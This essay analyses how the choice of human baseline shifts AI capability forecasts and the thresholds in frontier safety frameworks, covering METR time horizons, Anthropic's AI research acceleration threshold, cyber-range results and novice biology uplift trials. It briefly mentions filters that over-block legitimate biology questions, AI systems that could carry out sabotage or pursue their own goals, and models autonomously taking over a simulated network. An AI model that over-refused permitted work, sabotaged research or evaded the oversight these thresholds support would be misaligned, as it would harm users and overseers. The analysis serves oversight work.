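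Judging agents against human success rates is still a good idea, but using that baseline in a forecast requires data from people who are well paid to finish long tasks, which METR doesn't have.

### Two forecasts and what happened

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that agents would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That now looks too late. If the best agents had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, they need about two more doublings. They would reach one month around the middle of 2027 at the current rate, and in early 2028 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

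The forecast was slow because progress accelerated, which Kwa and colleagues had mentioned as a possibility. From o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a 207-day doubling time would have given a horizon of about ten hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already out. The reported figure is about four times that. (TH2 has different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the change of suite.)

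Changing the baseline from contractors to maintainers would hide the original forecast's error. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on tasks of every length, the one-month date would move from mid-2027 to somewhere between March and October 2028. Most of that period falls inside the forecast's range, but the forecast was about contractors' time, so its agreement with a result in maintainers' time would be accidental.

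In January 2026, Cotra forecast the time horizon that the best AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the trend might have sped up, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

By March, Cotra thought her earlier forecast was much too low. METR's suite had 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. The old suite couldn't measure it, because METR considers the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

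A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March forecast. At a doubling every 3.6 months, going from 24 hours to 40 takes less than three months and going from 40 to 100 takes less than five, so both forecasts were off by less than five months. A constant gap between contractors and maintainers would add more than that, 8 to 15 months.

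The human baseline could also change which of Cotra's forecasts did better. If the tasks that METR thinks take people 40 hours actually take 20, her January median of 24 hours was nearly right, but if they take 80, her March guess was closer.

Cotra also wonders whether human time will remain a useful measure for much longer tasks. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project often goes faster when different people build different parts. A METR colleague has therefore suggested using the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time.

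Measuring tasks in team time would probably lower the slope, because teams save the most time on long projects. For example, a team might take an hour on a one-hour task, because splitting it doesn't help, but finish a 160-hour project in 40 hours. Then γ would be log 40/log 160, or about 0.73, and a doubling time of 3.6 months measured in one person's time would become about five months measured in team time.

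## How the baseline changes whether a policy threshold is met

A company's decision about whether a new model needs stronger safeguards can depend on which people it compares the model with. The company has to make that decision before release, whereas a forecaster who is eight months off can correct the forecast later.

Most of the rules come from the companies' own safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards for each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, these voluntary policies have also served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act.

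### The people in the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) has the most precise human standard. It sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. It meets the second if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist.

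Footnotes define the terms of the second threshold. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and there might be only hundreds of suitable specialists in the world. "Otherwise" means a world without AI models better than those of 2023. Anthropic thus specifies the people, their resources and their tools, which many benchmark developers don't.

The second threshold used to refer to state weapons programs with moderate resources. It is unclear which version is easier to meet. A state program may have its own specialists and so gain less from a model, but a team without specialists needs more help from the model.

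The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Novices are people with a basic relevant technical background, not laypeople. Critical includes helping an expert develop a new threat. In AI research, a model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a "mid-career research engineer" as an assistant.

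OpenAI defines its cybersecurity thresholds by the targets a model can attack rather than by comparison with people. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a cybersecurity level based partly on how much time a model saved human operators, but the 2025 version dropped that level.

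The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold for automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Its biology threshold refers to actors with low to medium resources, while its cybersecurity threshold doesn't refer to any particular human. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to define their own tiers of risk. The code mentions lowering barriers for malicious actors but doesn't specify how skilled those actors are.

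| Framework | AI research | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company's whole research staff, or its past rate of progress | No separate threshold | People with basic technical backgrounds; a funded team that lacks a leading specialist |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A mid-career engineer (High); a superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace (Critical) | No human specified | Novices (High); experts (Critical) |
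| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any Google team working to improve AI, or the historical rate of progress | No human specified | Actors with low to medium resources |
| EU code, 2025 | No human specified | Malicious actors, skill unspecified | Malicious actors, skill unspecified |

### From a junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's threshold for AI research once used a much less demanding human baseline. The March 2025 version was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work (Anthropic, 2026). On February 10, 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

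Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under the current version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research, would also count.

Replacing everyone is far harder than replacing a new hire, so AI would meet this part of the threshold later. The old threshold required Anthropic to make a case that its models would not cause harm by pursuing goals of their own. After the rewrite, a separate threshold, which uses no human baseline, still calls for a similar case once companies rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage.

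Whether an agent meets a time-horizon threshold also depends on whose working time is used as the baseline. Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards when an agent reaches a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, a full working week. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in contractors' time meets the threshold. If the company's own researchers are five times as fast, the same agent has an eight-hour horizon in their time and falls well short.

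| Invented threshold | Horizon in contractors' time: 40 hours | Horizon in insiders' time: 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | Met | Just met |
| One working week (40 hours) | Just met | Not met |
| One working month (167 hours) | Not met | Not met |

Contractors are a reasonable baseline for a threshold about entry-level researchers, since neither group knows the company's code at first. Insiders' times fit better for a threshold about the whole research staff. But even a time horizon of 40 hours, measured using insiders' times, would not show that an agent could replace them, because the agent would still fail half of the tasks that take insiders that long.

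*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, proposes that developers halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% horizon has reached two months. If a month means 167 working hours and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an agent that starts from 40 hours on a contractor baseline would reach that threshold around October 2027. If the baseline were people who work five times as fast, the agent would reach it in mid-2028. Keeping the contractor baseline but counting every hour in a calendar month, about 730, would also delay the halt until mid-2028. To be usable, the rule would have to define both the human baseline and the length of a month in hours.

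### Comparing research with its own past

Tests on individual tasks are becoming less useful for this threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements between models. The company's other criterion, the pace of progress, avoids this problem because it measures how fast AI is improving instead of what a model can do alone.

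Anthropic defines doubling the pace as making two years' normal progress in one. If training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The company compares the current pace with the one it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. This threshold therefore also has a human baseline, which is Anthropic's researchers before AI did much of their work.

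METR investigated this pace at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

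In the main published measurement, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Adding recent internal models, by contrast, raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

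The historical period matters just as much. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, research in METR's comparison period moved faster than it would have with human researchers alone. If they would have made progress at 80% of that period's pace, the current pace would be 1.9/0.8, or about 2.4 times theirs, which is above Anthropic's threshold. But if the period was unusually slow, and the normal human pace was 20% higher, the ratio would be only about 1.6, which is below the threshold.

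METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't check much of this reasoning.

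On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The policy also allows for this, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

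### Faster progress or faster researchers

The February version of the threshold could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. The difference is large because progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' productivity.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Take the earlier example, in which compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress. To double the total while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight,

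speed of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, labor would have to increase ninefold (3²). Cotra widens this to a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty in the first step, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find as research advances. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The square-root relationship is a strong assumption, and Cotra says substantially higher or lower figures are plausible.

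If the threshold had referred to productivity, Anthropic might have met it months earlier. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Kwa based the estimate on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling and conclusion.

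In July, Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold. Suppose progress keeps a constant pace with AI but would have slowed to half that pace without it. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what people would now achieve alone. Anthropic wouldn't count this as meeting the threshold, which is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress, because a constant pace gives little reason to expect further acceleration. This is sensible, but it means the threshold doesn't measure how much of the research depends on AI.

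### Well-protected networks instead of people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has rated the difficulty of its cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. The highest level in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is expert, for tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. By the end of 2025, models could complete about half of the apprentice-level tasks.

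These levels are easy to understand, but unlike a measured baseline, a label such as "needs ten years' experience" does not show how often people with that experience succeed or how long they take. People of similar standing can differ greatly, as the penetration testers did when they scored between 25 and 111 points on the same network.

The institute's hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, is closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical. The network has strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the institute reported in December that both models had taken over the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The two GPT-6 models worked without human help and did original security research.

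OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High. It concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next frontier model. The institute believes the Zero Energy result supports a Critical rating for both Astra models.

The result is strong evidence for that rating because OpenAI's threshold requires success against hardened targets, regardless of how many human experts could do the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, less than three hours' pay for a penetration tester at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used.

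People still affect the difficulty, because how "hardened" a network is depends on the skill of whoever protected it. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A company with a security team watching its systems might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. For a threshold based on real attacks, defenders may therefore be the most important people missing from the test. Testing with both skilled and ordinary security teams would show how much difference defenders make.

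### Novices with and without the model

In biology, the first threshold is about uplift, which a model's own exam results can't measure because the person using the model may not know what to ask, may misunderstand the answer, or may lack the practical skill to apply it.

Evaluators therefore give the model to about half of a group of novices, chosen at random, and use the rest as the control group. Experts would make a poor control group. If 80% of experts can already do a task, the model can raise their success rate by at most 20 percentage points, and comparing experts without the model to novices with it would mix the effect of the model with the effect of expertise.

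*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the control group's success rate. More people completed the individual tasks, and the study's additional analysis of those tasks suggested that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The interval around this estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it was compatible with AI lowering success somewhat or raising it a lot.

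The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable. The result might also have differed with slightly more experienced people, because the control group's success rate was so low. Someone who has the practical skill to attempt every step but lacks some of the knowledge could gain more from a model than a complete beginner could.

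OpenAI compares the model with what was available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its second biology threshold, compares it with the AI of 2023. These baselines are fixed, but a control group with ordinary internet access now sees AI-written search summaries, so it doesn't quite match either one. If existing tools help the control group, the trial will understate how much AI has added since 2021.

### Early and late triggers

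When a threshold is about replacing people, a weaker human baseline triggers safeguards earlier, because an agent will match contractors before it matches a company's best researchers. For thresholds about helping people, a less skilled baseline can instead delay safeguards. A model needs less capability to help a trained chemist through one difficult step than to guide a beginner through the whole process, so a threshold that requires success by beginners may be met later.

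The right choice depends on the costs of being wrong. Let C be the cost of applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, L the loss from failing to apply them to one that does, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Applying them is better when

pL > (1 − p)C

or, rearranged, when p > C/(C + L). If a late trigger would be 99 times as costly as an early one, a 1% chance of danger is enough. If the two costs are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%.

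This favors an early trigger for irreversible harms, such as a successful biological attack. Safeguards also take time to build, and capabilities may keep improving in the meantime. The critique of OpenAI's framework uses this argument against the company's Critical threshold for AI research. One version of that threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Seven months at that pace would bring almost three years' worth of progress before the threshold was met.

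The case for a later trigger is that safeguards have drawbacks too. Filters that block dangerous biology questions may also block legitimate ones from students and vaccine researchers. Stronger security can slow a company's work, and a pause in development may let a competitor get ahead. A threshold met long before any serious danger appears may also lose credibility, and employees might treat the next warning as a formality.

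Anthropic makes a version of the competition argument. Its original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a careful company that stopped alone might leave the lead to less careful ones. This raises C for a pause but hardly changes it for less drastic measures, such as an outside review or closer monitoring.

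A company can tie different safeguards to different human baselines. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards. For example, a company could add monitoring when an AI matches entry-level researchers, and require much stronger security when it matches the whole staff. A mistake about whether the AI matches entry-level researchers would then have relatively minor consequences.

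A policy threshold can also trigger earlier if the burden of proof changes. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that a model had Critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic similarly promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it no longer wanted to rely only on its judgment about the entry-level threshold.

### Companies that measure themselves

A developer can influence whether its agent meets the threshold, without falsifying anything, by choosing the people, the historical period or the rule for deciding close cases. A company could compare its agent with its best staff to delay meeting the threshold, or with freelancers to make the agent look better in advertising.

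Anthropic's report on the pace of its research was one such close case. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate was slightly under twofold, and it considered an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

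A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates. "Less than two" accurately described the central estimate but made the result sound much clearer than it was.

Asking employees whether a model could do their work has similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the company counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

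Repeated changes to a threshold's wording can also make it harder to hold a company to it. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in February, April and July 2026, then declared it met in November. The company says the concept has proved difficult to put into practice, which seems fair because "twice as fast" can be read in many ways. Anthropic could have waited for a released model that plainly met the threshold, so the November decision is evidence that developers don't always choose the reading that postpones a threshold.

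Outside evaluators reduce the problem but may depend on the developer for access. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact non-public information and dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. According to the critique of OpenAI's framework, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. The human baseline for that category also consists largely of the developer's own employees, whom outsiders can't easily recruit or test.
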